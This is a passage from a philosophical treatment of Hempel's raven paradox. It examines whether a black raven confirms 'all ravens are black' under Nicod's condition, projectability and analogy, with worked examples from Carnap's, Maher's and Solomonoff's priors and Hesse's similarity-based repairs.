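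There is a reason to accept some such limit even without projectability. Suppose the reasoner knows that an object is either a black raven or a white dove, and there are other objects she knows nothing about. Nicod's condition for "all ravens are black" (H) requires that finding the object to be the raven raise the probability of H. The same condition for the equivalent wording "whatever is not black is not a raven" requires that finding it to be the dove also raise the probability of H. But her present probability for H is a weighted average of its values in the two cases, so it cannot be lower than both. Her knowledge concerns a single object, so it counts as separate-object background. Hence no prior satisfies the unlimited condition for both wordings of the law.

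Afshar and Sunehag state the condition without this limit. But they also prove a conflict about objects the reasoner has not begun to describe. This conflict requires a different kind of background knowledge, and the proof starts from a reasoner who has a complete list of the ravens.

### A list of the ravens

Suppose that objects 1 to k are ravens, that the remaining objects are not, and that the reasoner knows this but knows nobody's colour. H is then true exactly when objects 1 to k are all black. Theorem 4.1 derives three results from weak projectability for "black":

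- Finding that one of the ravens is black raises the probability of H.
- Finding that one of the other objects is black does not lower it.
- Finding that one of the other objects is not black does not raise it.

The proof writes the probability of H as a product with one factor for each raven on the list. With three ravens, it is the probability that raven 1 is black, times the probability that raven 2 is black given that raven 1 is, times the probability that raven 3 is black given that the other two are. If the reasoner finds a white shoe, projectability implies that the first factor cannot rise, because the shoe is not black. The same is true of the second factor, with "raven 1 is black" added to the background, and of the third, with "ravens 1 and 2 are black" added. Projectability still applies because these additions are statements about single objects. Since no factor can rise, the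 probability of H cannot rise. If the shoe is black, the same argument shows that the probability of H cannot fall.

If raven 3 turns out to be black, projectability again prevents the other factors from falling. The factor for raven 3 also drops out, because only two ravens could still be exceptions. That factor was below 1, so the probability of H rises, even for someone with the uniform prior, who learns nothing about the other two ravens.

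The result about the white shoe conflicts with Nicod's condition. The shoe is neither black nor a raven, so by that condition it should raise the probability of H, as a favourable case of "whatever is not black is not a raven". To get a conflict about a black raven, we swap the roles of the properties. The reasoner now has a list of the non-black objects, and H is true exactly when none of them is a raven. By the same proof, finding that one of the black objects is a raven cannot raise the probability of H. With two objects, one of them not black, this is the earlier two-object proof.

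In both versions, the conflict comes from projecting between objects known to differ, from a shoe to ravens or from a black object to non-black ones. A reasoner who limits projectability to objects she knows the same things about will therefore accept the result about a black raven on the list but not the two results about other objects, and she can keep Nicod's condition in this setting.

### A gap in the proof from analogy

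Afshar and Sunehag also use reasoning by analogy to derive the first result, that a black raven on the list raises the probability of H. They again go through the ravens one at a time, arguing that raven k being black makes each of the others more likely to be black. But we already know from the list that the observed object is a raven, and the proviso to their rule of analogy excludes this case.

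One repair is to drop that part of the proviso. This gives the version of the rule that exchangeability supports, and the proof then works without changes.

A simpler repair needs no rule of induction. The theorem on verified consequences, which *Confirmation Theory* also states, shows that finding a known raven to be black raises the probability of H under every prior, provided that neither H nor the bird's colour was already settled. The derivations from analogy and from projectability are therefore both unnecessary. A reasoner's agreement with Nicod's condition here is also no evidence that she accepts either rule, since someone who rejected both would have to agree too.

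*Confirmation Theory* suggests that this theorem may explain why Nicod's condition seems so plausible. People may not distinguish "a black raven confirms the law" from "given that something is a raven, its being black confirms the law". The second claim is true for all priors under the same provisos. Afshar and Sunehag offer a competing explanation, that people confuse the condition with analogy.

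### Knowing how many, but not which

Nobody has a list of all the ravens in the world, but someone might know how many there are. This count is not separate-object background, and projectability for "raven" fails when the count is our background knowledge, as it did for the captives. But if the prior is exchangeable and the question is whether all ravens are black, Theorem 4.2 lets us replace the count with a list.

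Take three objects, exactly two of which are ravens. The ravens could be 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. An exchangeable prior makes these three lists equally probable. It also makes the combination of a list with H equally probable for each list, because H treats all objects alike. Therefore

pr(H | exactly two ravens) = 3 × pr(H and ravens are 1 and 2) / (3 × pr(ravens are 1 and 2)),

and the 3s cancel, leaving the probability of H given the list "1 and 2". If she now finds that object 3 is a black raven, two lists remain possible. They are equally probable by the same symmetry, and this time a 2 cancels. For N objects and k ravens, the number that cancels is the number of ways to choose k objects out of N, or, once she has found one raven, k − 1 out of the remaining N − 1.

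Theorem 4.3 combines the two results and applies to any exchangeable prior that satisfies weak projectability for separate-object background. The reasoner at first knows only a total, then learns the complete description of an object she had not examined. So limiting Nicod's condition to undescribed objects no longer removes the conflict, though the background knowledge is no longer of the permitted kind. The table shows the effect that each rule requires the observation to have on the law that all ravens are black.

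| Object observed | She knows how many ravens there are | She knows how many non-black things there are |
|---|---|---|
| Black raven | All three rules: confirms | Projectability: does not confirm. Nicod: confirms. Analogy: no verdict |
| Non-black non-raven | Projectability: does not confirm. Nicod: confirms. Analogy: no verdict | All three rules: confirms |
| Black non-raven | Projectability: does not disconfirm. Nicod and analogy: no verdict | Projectability: does not disconfirm. Nicod and analogy: no verdict |
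| Non-black raven | Refutes the law | Refutes the law |

Projectability and Nicod's condition conflict over a green apple if a reasoner knows how many ravens there are, and over a black raven if she knows how many non-black things there are. Afshar and Sunehag find projectability more intuitive in the black raven case, and support this with an example about a bag that contains four non-black objects.

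They credit analogy with never conflicting with either of the other rules in this table, but this is a small advantage. Where analogy yields a conclusion, that conclusion follows from exchangeability and the theorem on verified consequences, so it holds under any exchangeable prior. Where the other two rules conflict, analogy yields no conclusion, so it could not have conflicted with them.

### When some objects are completely described

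In ordinary life, a birdwatcher is more likely to have examined some objects fully and others not at all. Suppose that none of those she has examined is a non-black raven. She now finds that a new object, a, is a black raven. Let R be the statement that none of the other unexamined objects is a non-black raven. Before she examines a, the law is true if R is true and a is no exception either. Afterwards, it is true if R is true. So the observation multiplies the probability of the law by

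[pr(R | FGa.D) / pr(R | D)] × [1 / pr(a is no exception | R.D)].

The second bracket measures the effect of removing one possible exception. It is always greater than 1, because before the observation the object a might have been a non-black raven. The first bracket measures the change in her opinion about the objects she has not seen, and it can be above or below 1. In the two-object world with Carnap's prior, the probability of the law rose by a factor of 1.333, from 0.6 to 0.8. The change of opinion about the other object contributes 0.8/0.75, or 1.067, and the removal of a possible exception contributes 1/0.8, or 1.25. Most of the support that the black raven gave to the law thus came from removing a possible exception.

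Theorem 3.1 shows that Nicod's condition holds in this setting if observing a black raven never makes it more probable that another unexamined object is a non-black raven, whatever separate-object background she has about other things. Under this assumption, each unexamined object is at least as likely as before to conform to the law. Multiplying these probabilities together, as with the list of ravens, shows that the first bracket is at least 1. Since the second bracket is greater than 1, the law becomes more probable. The uniform prior satisfies this assumption because the observation doesn't change the probabilities for other objects. Carnap's formula also satisfies it for the backgrounds that the proof uses, because each black raven makes a non-black one less probable.

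Theorem 3.2 gives conditions under which Nicod's condition fails because a black raven makes the law less probable. Learning that an object a is a black raven must always make it more probable that another unexamined object is a non-black raven. This increase must exceed the probability that a is an exception to the law, given that all the other unexamined objects conform to it.

The birdwatcher on the island illustrates both the theorem and its limits. She initially considers it equally likely that ravens are scarce (a bird has a 0.1 chance of being a black raven and a 0.1 chance of being a raven of another colour) or common (0.3 and 0.6). Seeing a black raven makes it more likely that ravens are common, and so raises the probability that the next bird is a non-black raven from 0.35 to 0.475. The sighting's effect on the law's probability depends on how many birds there are.

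| Birds on the island | Probability that all ravens are black | The same after one black raven | Probability that a is an exception if no other bird is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.485 | 0.525 | 0.254 |
| 3 | 0.397 | 0.323 | 0.182 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.183 | 0.119 |
| 10 | 0.174 | 0.097 | 0.100 |

With two birds, Nicod's condition holds because removing a possible exception has the larger effect. With three or more, it fails because the increased chance of an exception among the other birds outweighs that effect. The theorem guarantees failure only with five or more birds, where the last column falls below 0.125, so its conditions are sufficient for failure but not necessary.

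Afshar and Sunehag observe that in a large world, removing one possible exception should hardly matter, since if every other object conforms to the law, the last one very probably does too. Whether a black raven supports the law then depends mostly on what it suggests about unseen objects. They think that for some predicates, a conforming instance clearly suggests exceptions. For example, seeing an old ogre would make us take the possibility of young ogres more seriously. Maher's counterexample to Nicod's condition, in which ravens, like ogres, are initially very improbable, also meets the conditions of Theorem 3.2.

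They conclude that in this setting Nicod's condition is not significantly more reasonable than its denial. The theorems give this only limited support, because both require the evidence to count in the same direction whatever else the reasoner knows. A birdwatcher could treat her first black raven mainly as a sign that ravens are common, and her thousandth mainly as a sign that ravens are black. Neither theorem applies to her, and she seems more typical than someone whose thousandth black raven still makes her expect more ravens of other colours.

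### When the number of objects is unknown

Afshar and Sunehag extend these proofs to a world of unknown size by averaging over the possible sizes, assuming that the observation does not change the probability of any size. This assumption is often reasonable for a reasoner who has examined some objects completely. If the probability she gives to a particular object being a black raven does not depend on how many other objects exist, then finding that it is one does not change her probabilities for the size of the world.

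The assumption generally fails for a reasoner who knows how many ravens there are. If a world of v objects contains exactly k ravens, an exchangeable prior gives each object a probability of k/v of being a raven. Finding that a particular object is a raven therefore favours small worlds, unless ravens are more often black in large worlds by exactly enough to compensate.

This can reverse the result. Suppose an island has exactly two ravens and either 10 or 1,000 birds, with equal probability. The birdwatcher thinks ravens on small islands are usually white, so she gives each raven a 0.2 chance of being black if there are 10 birds and a 0.9 chance if there are 1,000. The two ravens' colours are independent given the number of birds. She then picks a bird at random and finds that it is a black raven.

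| | 10 birds | 1,000 birds | Size unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that both ravens are black | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.425 |
| The same after the black raven | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.230 |

Observing a black raven supports the law for each possible island size but undermines it overall. A random bird is far more likely to be a black raven on the small island (0.04) than on the large one (0.0018), so finding one makes it 96% probable that the island is small, and the law is unlikely to be true on the small island.

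This problem does not arise if we instead assume, as Karmon (2026) does for another purpose in *Have Bayesians Solved the Paradox of the Ravens?*, that the number of objects is independent of whether all ravens are black. If this holds given the reasoner's background knowledge, the law has the same initial probability whatever the number of objects. An observation that raises this probability for every number of objects must then raise the law's overall probability, even if it also changes how probable each number is. The assumption suits a reasoner who knows how many ravens there are, since additional birds of other kinds cannot be exceptions to the law. It suits a reasoner who doesn't know this less well, because a larger world usually has more possible exceptions.

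### Ravens in ordinary circumstances

The two-object proof extends to any world of known size with at least two objects by taking one object to be non-black and the rest black. It shows that no prior satisfies both weak projectability for "raven" and Nicod's condition for "all ravens are black" with every separate-object background. A black raven may still support the law for someone with ordinary knowledge of birds.

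Fitelson and Hawthorne distinguish four versions of Nicod's condition, on which a favourable case confirms a law given some possible background knowledge, our actual background knowledge, no background knowledge, or every possible background. They regard the version about some background as too weak to be very useful, and credit Good with refuting the version about every background in 1967. In Good's example, we know that a bird comes at random from one of two populations. One has 100 black ravens, no other ravens and a million other birds. The other has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. The bird turns out to be a black raven, which is about ten times as probable if it comes from the second population. If the two populations were equally probable at first, the probability that all ravens are black falls from 0.5 to about 0.09. Afshar and Sunehag's theorems show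 that anyone who accepts projectability must also reject a weaker version, which covers only separate-object backgrounds. In practice, the version about our actual background matters most.

Given that background, a black raven confirms the law if the probability that a randomly chosen object is a raven does not depend on whether the law is true. If the law is true, every raven is black, so the probability of drawing a black raven equals the probability of drawing a raven. If the law is false, the probability of drawing a black raven is lower, because some ravens are not black. The standard probabilistic treatment of the raven paradox assumes this independence, and also assumes that the probability of drawing a non-black object does not depend on whether the law is true.

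Knowing each of the two totals in Theorem 4.3 guarantees one of these assumptions. If we know that k of N objects are ravens, the probability of drawing a raven is k/N whether or not the law is true. If we know the number of non-black things, the same holds for drawing one. In real life we know neither total, but Afshar and Sunehag accept that the number of ravens is much easier to estimate, so our situation is closer to the one in which all three rules agree that a black raven confirms the law.

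Fitelson and Hawthorne consider the standard independence assumptions too strong and use weaker ones to prove that a black raven supports the law more than a non-black non-raven does. For example, it is enough that non-black things are more probable than ravens by the same factor whether or not the law is true. But this comparison can hold even if a black raven lowers the probability of the law, as long as a non-black non-raven lowers it more. Their result therefore does not establish Nicod's condition, and they do not intend it to.

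The condition looks less secure for objects that are neither black nor ravens. On the standard treatment, each such object supports the law, but too little to matter. Karmon replies that we see an enormous number of them. He measures support by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio (how many times more probable the evidence is if the law is true than if it is false), so that support from separate observations can be added. Suppose we think that if not all ravens are black, then 90% of them are. One black raven then provides support of 0.105 (in natural logarithms), and the non-black non-ravens we can expect to see per black raven provide about 0.100 in total. Someone who had never seen a raven could therefore learn nearly as much about ravens' colour by looking at enough non-black objects of other kinds.

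Karmon concludes that a non-black non-raven should provide no support for the law that all ravens are black. This requires drawing a non-black non-raven to be exactly as probable if the law is true as if it is false, and he sees no statistical reason for our priors to make these probabilities equal. Theorem 4.3 suggests a reason in the case of ravens. If we know roughly how many ravens there are, and think that the colours of other things are unrelated to theirs, then the probability of drawing a non-black non-raven is nearly the same whether or not the law is true. Nicod's condition would then hold for "all ravens are black" but fail, or very nearly fail, for "whatever is not black is not a raven". Karmon could answer that this depends on what we know about ravens, whereas the paradox arises for many other pairs of properties.

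## Calculated examples: Carnap's, Maher's and Solomonoff's probability functions

Whether a black raven supports the law that all ravens are black depends on the prior, and three well-known priors give different results. Under Carnap's functions, a black raven supports the law if the reasoner knows nothing else. Under a later function of Maher's, it can count heavily against the law. Under a prior that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, it sometimes supports the law and sometimes counts against it.

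A calculation with one probability function can show that the laws of probability do not require anyone to accept a rule, or that several rules are compatible in some setting, but it cannot show that a sensible person would reason according to that function. Afshar and Sunehag make this criticism of Maher's two papers on the ravens, and add that a calculation does not explain why people find a rule plausible. Anyone who finds the result counterintuitive can still attribute it to the choice of function.

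Maher gives a standard for judging that reply in *A Conception of Inductive Logic*, where he treats a probability function as a precise substitute for the vague, ordinary notion of probability. Such a substitute can be better or worse, but not right or wrong. It should resemble the ordinary notion, be simple and obey general laws. A conflict with a firm judgement therefore counts against a function but does not necessarily rule it out.

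### Carnap's functions

Carnap's formula can be rewritten to show what λ does. If n_i of the n objects examined so far fit a description whose initial probability is γ_i, the next one fits it with probability

[n/(n + λ)] × (n_i/n) + [λ/(n + λ)] × γ_i.

This is a weighted average of the observed frequency and the initial probability. The two have equal weight after two observations if λ = 2, and after a hundred if λ = 100. Carnap tried various values on examples and concluded that λ should be about 1 or 2. Maher argues for 2. If a property starts with probability 1/2, he finds it natural to treat every long-run frequency between 0 and 1 as equally probable, and the formula matches this only when λ = 2. The initial probabilities depend on what the predicates mean. For colours, Carnap suggested measuring how much of the space of possible colours each one takes up, so if red fills a twentieth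 of the space, its initial probability is 1/20.

We can use the formula to calculate the probability of the law in a world of N objects, with λ = 4 and an initial probability of 1/4 for each complete description. If the first n objects conform to the law, the next one conforms with probability (n + 3)/(n + 4). Multiplying these fractions for all N objects gives the law an initial probability of 3/(N + 3), which rises to (n + 3)/(N + 3) after n conforming objects. In a world of 1,000 objects, the first observation raises it from 3/1003 to 4/1003, whether the object is a black raven or a green apple.

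Maher (1999), in *Inductive Logic and the Ravens Paradox*, used Carnap's inductive logic to work out which of the principles behind the paradox is false. He argued that, without background knowledge, Nicod's condition holds and so does the paradoxical conclusion that a green apple supports the law that all ravens are black. The false principle is then that the apple is irrelevant to the law. Maher also identified a true principle that people might confuse with the false one. This is plausibly Hempel's point, which holds on Carnap's formula, that an object's colour is no evidence about ravens if we already know the object is not a raven.

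The formula gives the law equal support from every conforming object, whatever its kind, which produces odd results when all the objects are of one kind. The table continues the example with 1,000 objects.

| What the reasoner has seen | Probability that all ravens are black | Probability that the next raven is black |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.003 | 0.5 |
| 500 green apples | 0.501 | 0.5 |
| 500 black ravens | 0.501 | 0.998 |

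After 500 apples, she has learned nothing about the colour of ravens. She finds the law much more probable only because she now expects hardly any ravens, and so hardly any exceptions. On this function, apples support the law just as well as black ravens do, so it offers little support to someone who defends Nicod's condition as a way of learning from black ravens. The function also does not yield the usual probabilistic solution of the paradox, on which an apple does support the law, but only very slightly.

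With two objects, Carnap's prior already violated Nicod's condition when the reasoner knew the colour of each. The same happens in larger worlds. Suppose that there are ten objects, seven of them black and three not, and that she does not know what kind of thing any of them is. The law is true if none of the three non-black objects is a raven. With the same λ and initial probabilities, the chance that a particular non-black object is not a raven is

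(non-black non-ravens found + 1)/(non-black objects classified + 2).

The law therefore has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. Black objects do not appear in the formula, so the probability stays at 1/4 if one of them, or all seven, turn out to be ravens, although Nicod's condition requires it to rise each time. If one of the non-black objects turns out not to be a raven, the probability of the law rises to 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. So the condition holds when the law is worded "whatever is not black is not a raven" but fails when it is worded "all ravens are black".

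Is the fault in the rule or in the function? Carnap's functions do satisfy simple analogy, as *Analogy and Confirmation Theory* notes, but for rare kinds they satisfy it far too well. Suppose that λ is 2, that an object has an initial probability of 0.001 of being a raven, and that a raven has an initial probability of 0.1 of being black. The formula then gives a raven the probability

(black ravens seen + 0.0002)/(ravens seen + 0.002)

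of being black. The constant that slows down learning about ravens is no longer 2 but 0.002, because it shrinks in proportion to how improbable ravens were. One black raven raises the probability that the next is black from 0.1 to 0.998. One white raven would have made the reasoner just as sure of the opposite. Carnap chose λ to give a sensible rate of learning, and for an unfamiliar kind of bird this rate is absurd. The function's agreement with Nicod's condition in 1999 is therefore weak evidence for the condition, since it depends on jumping to conclusions about ravens from a single bird.

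### Maher's mixture

Maher's 2004 function, the one from the example of green and unexamined objects, allows that being a raven and being black may or may not be statistically independent. If they are independent, the reasoner applies Carnap's formula to "raven" and to "black" separately and multiplies the results. If they are not, she applies it to the complete descriptions, as before. Her final probabilities are an average of the two. Maher finds the two possibilities equally plausible before any evidence, so he gives each a weight of 1/2.

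In *Probability captures the logic of scientific confirmation*, Maher works through a world with just two objects. He sets λ at 2, the initial probability of being a raven at 0.001, and that of being black at 0.1. The probability of being a raven is low because "raven" is a very specific description, and a reasoner without evidence has no more reason to expect ravens than many other kinds of thing. Object a then turns out to be a black raven.

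| | Before | After, if the properties are dependent | After, if they are independent | After, on Maher's function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b is a raven | 0.001 | 0.334 | 0.334 | 0.334 |
| b is black, given that it is a raven | 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.4 | 0.699 |
| b is a non-black raven | 0.0009 | 0.0006 | 0.2004 | 0.1005 |
| All ravens are black | 0.9985 | 0.9994 | 0.7996 | 0.8995 |

The law is false if at least one object is a non-black raven. Each object is one with probability 0.0009, and both are with probability 0.0003, so the law's initial probability is 1 − 0.0018 + 0.0003 = 0.9985. The column for dependent properties is Carnap's function, on which a black raven supports the law. If the properties are independent, then after a is observed to be a black raven, b is a raven with probability (1 + 0.002)/3 = 0.334 and black with probability (1 + 0.2)/3 = 0.4, so it is a non-black raven with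 probability 0.334 × 0.6 = 0.2004. The two possibilities keep their equal weights, because a black raven was equally improbable on both. Averaged over the two, the probability that b is a non-black raven is now 0.1005. Since a fits the law, the law's probability is 1 − 0.1005 = 0.8995.

Observing one black raven has thus made it less probable that all ravens are black, but much more probable that another raven would be black. The object b is an exception only if it is a raven and is not black, so the probability of an exception is the probability that b is a raven times the probability that b is not black if it is a raven. This product was 0.001 × 0.9 before the observation and is 0.334 × 0.301 after it. Projectability for "raven" raised the first factor more than three hundredfold, while analogy lowered the second by two thirds. Reasoning by analogy can therefore hold strongly where Nicod's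 condition fails because of projectability.

Maher compares the case to "All unicorns are white", which is almost certainly true, in the logician's sense, because there are almost certainly no unicorns. Discovering a white unicorn would make a brown one seem less incredible and the generalisation less secure. Carnap's function cannot reproduce this judgement, because on it a white unicorn makes further white unicorns more probable and brown ones less probable. Good had already argued in the 1960s that Nicod's condition could fail in this way without background knowledge. Maher replied in 1999 that Good's stated premises did not entail this conclusion, but acknowledged in 2004 that the reasoning works if a function allows one thing to be evidence about another that differs from it in some known respect.

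Splitting the observation into two steps shows which part of it lowers the law's probability. If the reasoner first learns only that a is a raven, the probability falls from 0.9985 to 0.090, since she thinks that ravens are usually not black. When she then learns that a is black, it rises to 0.8995. The colour supports the law strongly, but not enough to offset the discovery that ravens exist. If she had known from the start that b was a raven, finding that a is a black raven would have raised the law's probability from 0.090 to 0.699. The failure in Maher's example therefore depends on the reasoner seriously doubting that ravens exist, and it doesn't arise for someone who already knows of even one.

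The example depends much more on how improbable ravens are than on the equal weights. With the other values unchanged, Nicod's condition fails whenever independence has a weight above about half of one per cent, but it holds if the initial probability of being a raven exceeds about 0.105. The fall is larger in a world of 1,000 objects, where the black raven lowers the law's probability from about 0.99 to about 0.50, because if the properties are independent and ravens exist, some ravens will almost certainly not be black.

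In Maher's two-object world, every object that is not a raven supports the law. A green apple raises its probability from 0.9985 to 0.9994, and a black shoe raises it to 0.9995. But a green apple, like a black raven, does not support the law under all starting probabilities. The formula is symmetric in "raven" and "not black", so if non-black things had been as improbable as ravens were, and things other than ravens had started with probability 0.1, a green apple would have lowered the law's probability from 0.9985 to 0.8995.

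Observing a black shoe also changes the probability that a raven is black, as Maher thinks it should. If b is a raven, learning that a is a black shoe raises the probability that b is black from 0.1 to 0.25, whereas learning that a is a black raven raises it to 0.699.

The objection that Maher's function is worse for breaking an intuitive rule is less convincing than the same objection to Carnap's, because the unicorn example supports the same conclusion without any formula. Someone who knows no probability theory can follow the example, and the fall in confidence seems right. The exact figures are less reliable. Half of the weight still rests on Carnap's formula for complete descriptions, which jumps to 0.998, so the rise to 0.699 is probably too large. Correcting this would not save Nicod's condition. If the reasoner were less confident that another raven would be black, she would think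 an exception more probable, and the law's probability would fall further. Maher also had no satisfactory version for three or more properties, which limits what we can learn from his function about ordinary analogies.

Maher restricted the law to a finite population because, on his function as on Carnap's, "everything is black" has probability zero if there are infinitely many objects. He did not know whether the same was true of "all ravens are black", but de Finetti's theorem implies that it is. If the chance of a non-black raven is above zero, an infinite sequence will almost certainly contain one, and Maher's function gives no weight to a chance of exactly zero. Learning laws about an infinite series of objects therefore requires a different kind of prior.

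### Solomonoff's prior

Solomonoff's prior can give such laws a positive probability. Suppose we feed a universal computer, which can run any program, a string of ones and zeros produced by coin tosses, and it prints symbols one after another. The prior probability of a sequence of observations is the probability that the computer's output begins with that sequence. A program of L binary digits has probability 2^(−L), so sequences that short programs can produce are more probable than those that require long ones. No program is excluded until its output conflicts with the observations. Afshar and Sunehag mention this prior in a footnote as an alternative to the uniform prior for a reasoner with no knowledge.

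Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, applied Solomonoff's probability function to ravens. Each observation is one of four symbols, which stand for a black raven, a non-black raven, a black non-raven and a non-black non-raven. The law that all ravens are black is true of a sequence if the symbol for a non-black raven never occurs in it. A program that prints "black raven" forever is short, so the law starts with a substantial probability. If the observations come from a process that a computer could simulate and that never produces a non-black raven, the law's probability approaches 1. It does so extremely slowly, because a program that continues the observed sequence for, say, 10^(10^100) steps and then prints "non-black raven" is also short, and no feasible number of observations will eliminate it.

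The probability doesn't rise at every step, however. In Leike and Hutter's simplest example, the reasoner takes three sequences seriously:

- non-black non-ravens for ever, with probability about 1/2;
- black ravens for ever, with probability about 1/4;
- one black raven and then non-black ravens for ever, with probability about 1/4.

The law is true of the first two sequences, so its probability is about 3/4. Observing a black raven as the first object eliminates the first sequence and leaves the other two equally probable, so the law's probability falls to about 1/2. Mixing in a small share of Solomonoff's prior keeps every other sequence possible. Some universal computer would produce the resulting prior, so it counts as a version of Solomonoff's.

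That computer was chosen to produce this result, but Leike and Hutter prove that black ravens lower the law's probability at some steps whichever universal computer we use. Their proofs use the fact that an observation makes the law more probable exactly when it eliminates a smaller share of the weight behind the law than of the weight against it. In the example, the black raven eliminated two thirds of the weight behind the law and almost none of the weight against it.

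One theorem concerns a reasoner who has been observing a computable pattern, such as one green apple after another, and has become nearly certain that it will continue. If a black raven appears instead, all the programs that predicted another apple drop out. At least a fixed share of the remaining weight belongs to programs that will later print a non-black raven, however long the run of apples was. If that share is one in a thousand, a black raven must lower the probability that all ravens are black once that probability has passed 0.999. The proof works equally well for a black shoe, because the broken pattern undermines the law. The reasoner responds as most of us would on finding that our picture of the world was wrong.

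A second, stranger theorem is that the law's probability falls infinitely often on any computable sequence that conforms to the law, even one that consists entirely of black ravens. This happens because some programs print the observations so far and then compute for ever without printing another symbol. Since these programs never print a non-black raven, they contribute to the law's probability. The next observation refutes them and removes their contribution.

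Such losses outweigh the gains at steps whose number t has no short description. A program that departs from the true sequence at step t must in effect contain t, because we could recover t by running it beside a program for the true sequence and finding where their outputs differ. Any such program is therefore long and has very little weight. A program that stalls at t can be much shorter. It contains a simpler number n, prints n symbols and then, before printing each further symbol, searches for a short description of that step's number. At the first step whose number has none, the search never ends. Programs that will print a white raven only in the distant future are unaffected by this step, so the law loses a larger share of its weight than its rivals do.

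Solomonoff also defined a normalised version of the prior, which removes this effect. At each step, it rescales the probabilities of the next symbols so that they add up to 1, which leaves no probability for programs that stall. The programs that depart from the true sequence at a given step have roughly comparable weight for and against the law. Eventually the total weight against the law is small, so a similar loss removes a larger share of it than of the weight for the law. From then on, the law's probability rises with every observation.

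| Sequence without non-black ravens | Original prior | Normalised prior |
|---|---|---|
| Computable, and continuing as before | Law's probability falls infinitely often | Falls at most finitely often |
| Computable, until a black raven breaks the pattern late on | Falls | Falls |
| Long runs of non-black non-ravens, broken by black ravens at suitably chosen steps | Falls infinitely often | Falls infinitely often |
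| Random mixture of the three permitted kinds of object | Not settled | Not settled |

The last row, where the observations are random, is most like birdwatching. Any particular continuation is then about as hard to describe as any other, and the quantities in the proofs all shrink at the same rate. Whether a given black raven supports the law depends on the choice of computer and on the particular sequence observed. So the theorems show that Nicod's condition doesn't hold for every history of observations, but they leave open what a Solomonoff reasoner should conclude from a black raven met at random.

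Leike and Hutter blame the rule, not the prior. Their reasons include the raven paradox itself and Good's two populations of birds. They also describe a friend who collects atypical objects. If you know nothing about ravens, seeing a black one in her collection will hardly make you more confident that all ravens are black. They end by quoting the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who attributed many such paradoxes to "faulty intuition rather than faulty mathematics".

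These reasons establish less than Leike and Hutter need. The examples of the friend and the two populations both involve special background knowledge, which Hempel's version of the condition excludes. The reasons also do not show that Solomonoff's prior fails the condition for good reasons. It plausibly does in the case of the broken pattern, but not in the case of the stalling programs, where the law loses only the support it had from the hypothesis that observations are about to stop, which has nothing to do with ravens. Anyone who assumes there will be a next observation should use the normalised prior, and the strangest of the theorems then disappears. That theorem discredits the unnormalised prior at least as much as it discredits Nicod's condition.

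The normalised prior also violates projectability, a rule that Leike and Hutter do not discuss, because it can learn a pattern like the alternating emeralds. Suppose that black ravens and green apples have alternated for a very long time and that a black raven is due next. If the next object is black, the pattern has held, and the object after it is almost certainly not black. If the next object is not black, the pattern has broken, and the object after it has an appreciable chance of being black. Learning that the next object is black therefore lowers the probability that the following one is black. The drop is tiny, because the reasoner was already almost certain of the pattern, but it violates even weak projectability. The background knowledge here consists only of complete descriptions of separate objects. The prior violates reasoning by analogy in the same way after a long alternation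 of black and white ravens.

Both violations follow from the bounds that Leike and Hutter use in their proofs. So anyone who rejects Nicod's condition because Solomonoff's prior violates it would have to reject projectability and analogy for the same reason. Defenders of those two rules can limit them to objects whose order carries no information, but defenders of Nicod's condition can do the same, and the theorems do not show that it fails for random sequences.

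## Analogy by degree of similarity, and the objection to any general formula

The rule of analogy requires only that two objects share one property. Neither the rule nor Carnap's formula takes account of how alike the objects are in other ways. *Predictive Probability and Analogy by Similarity in Inductive Logic* (1995) points out that, under Carnap's formula, an object that does not fit a description has the same effect on the probability that the next object will fit it, however close the first comes to fitting. With λ = 4, the next object has probability 1/5 of being a non-black raven whether the first was a black raven or a black shoe, although only the black raven shares a property with a non-black raven.

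The effect is more serious when the reasoner knows of a difference. Suppose that b is a young raven and that the reasoner has examined only one bird, an old black raven. She has seen neither a young black raven nor a young raven of another colour, so the formula gives these two descriptions the same probability, and the chance that b is black stays at 1/2. Hesse proved in *Analogy and Confirmation Theory*, adapting a theorem of the philosopher Peter Achinstein, that under Carnap's λ functions one known difference between two objects cancels the analogy between them, however many properties they share.

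Hesse thought this a very serious limitation, because the objects in real inductions always differ in some known way. A reasoner could ignore a difference if she knew a law according to which it was irrelevant, but she could have learned that law only by ignoring differences among earlier instances.

### Early repairs

Hesse proposed three conditions for a better function. If a and b share some properties and differ in others, learning that a has a further property should make it more probable that b has it too, at least if the similarities outweigh the differences. This effect should increase with the weight of the similarities. And an object that has the further property should support b's having it more than an equally dissimilar object that lacks it.

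A mixture that Carnap had sketched satisfies all three. Maher later used a version of it for two properties, and Hesse extended it to three or more:

pr(world) = η × pr_separate(world) + (1 − η) × pr_joint(world).

As in Maher's function, pr_separate treats the properties as independent and pr_joint works with complete descriptions. The weight η lies between 0 and 1. The table shows the probability that b, a young raven, is black, with λ = 2 and η = 1/2.

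| Object a | Joint only | Separate only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young black raven | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.755 |
| Old black raven | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.595 |
| Old black bird of another kind | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.567 |
| Old non-black bird of another kind | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.433 |

The mixture ranks the four cases as Hesse wanted, but oddly, the shared species helps by suggesting that species has nothing to do with colour. Neither part of the mixture distinguishes the two middle rows on its own. Two birds of the same kind are more probable if the properties are independent, so finding that both are ravens raises the weight of pr_separate from 0.5 to 0.571, while finding that they are of different kinds lowers it to 0.4. On pr_separate, any black bird supports the prediction, so the higher weight makes the old black raven give more support than the other old black bird.

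Huttegger makes a related criticism of Maher's version, that giving weight to independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for the intended analogies. If the independent part of the mixture fixed each property's chance at exactly 1/2, the last three figures in the table would all return to 0.5. The mixture also treats every property alike, so a young black bird of another species supports the prediction exactly as much as an old black raven does, although most people would expect species to be a better guide to colour than age.

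The Finnish philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto built resemblance into the formula directly. Spohn describes his first rule, which adjusts the probability of any description that no examined object fits:

Carnap's probability × (resemblance to what the reasoner has seen / average resemblance of all unseen descriptions).

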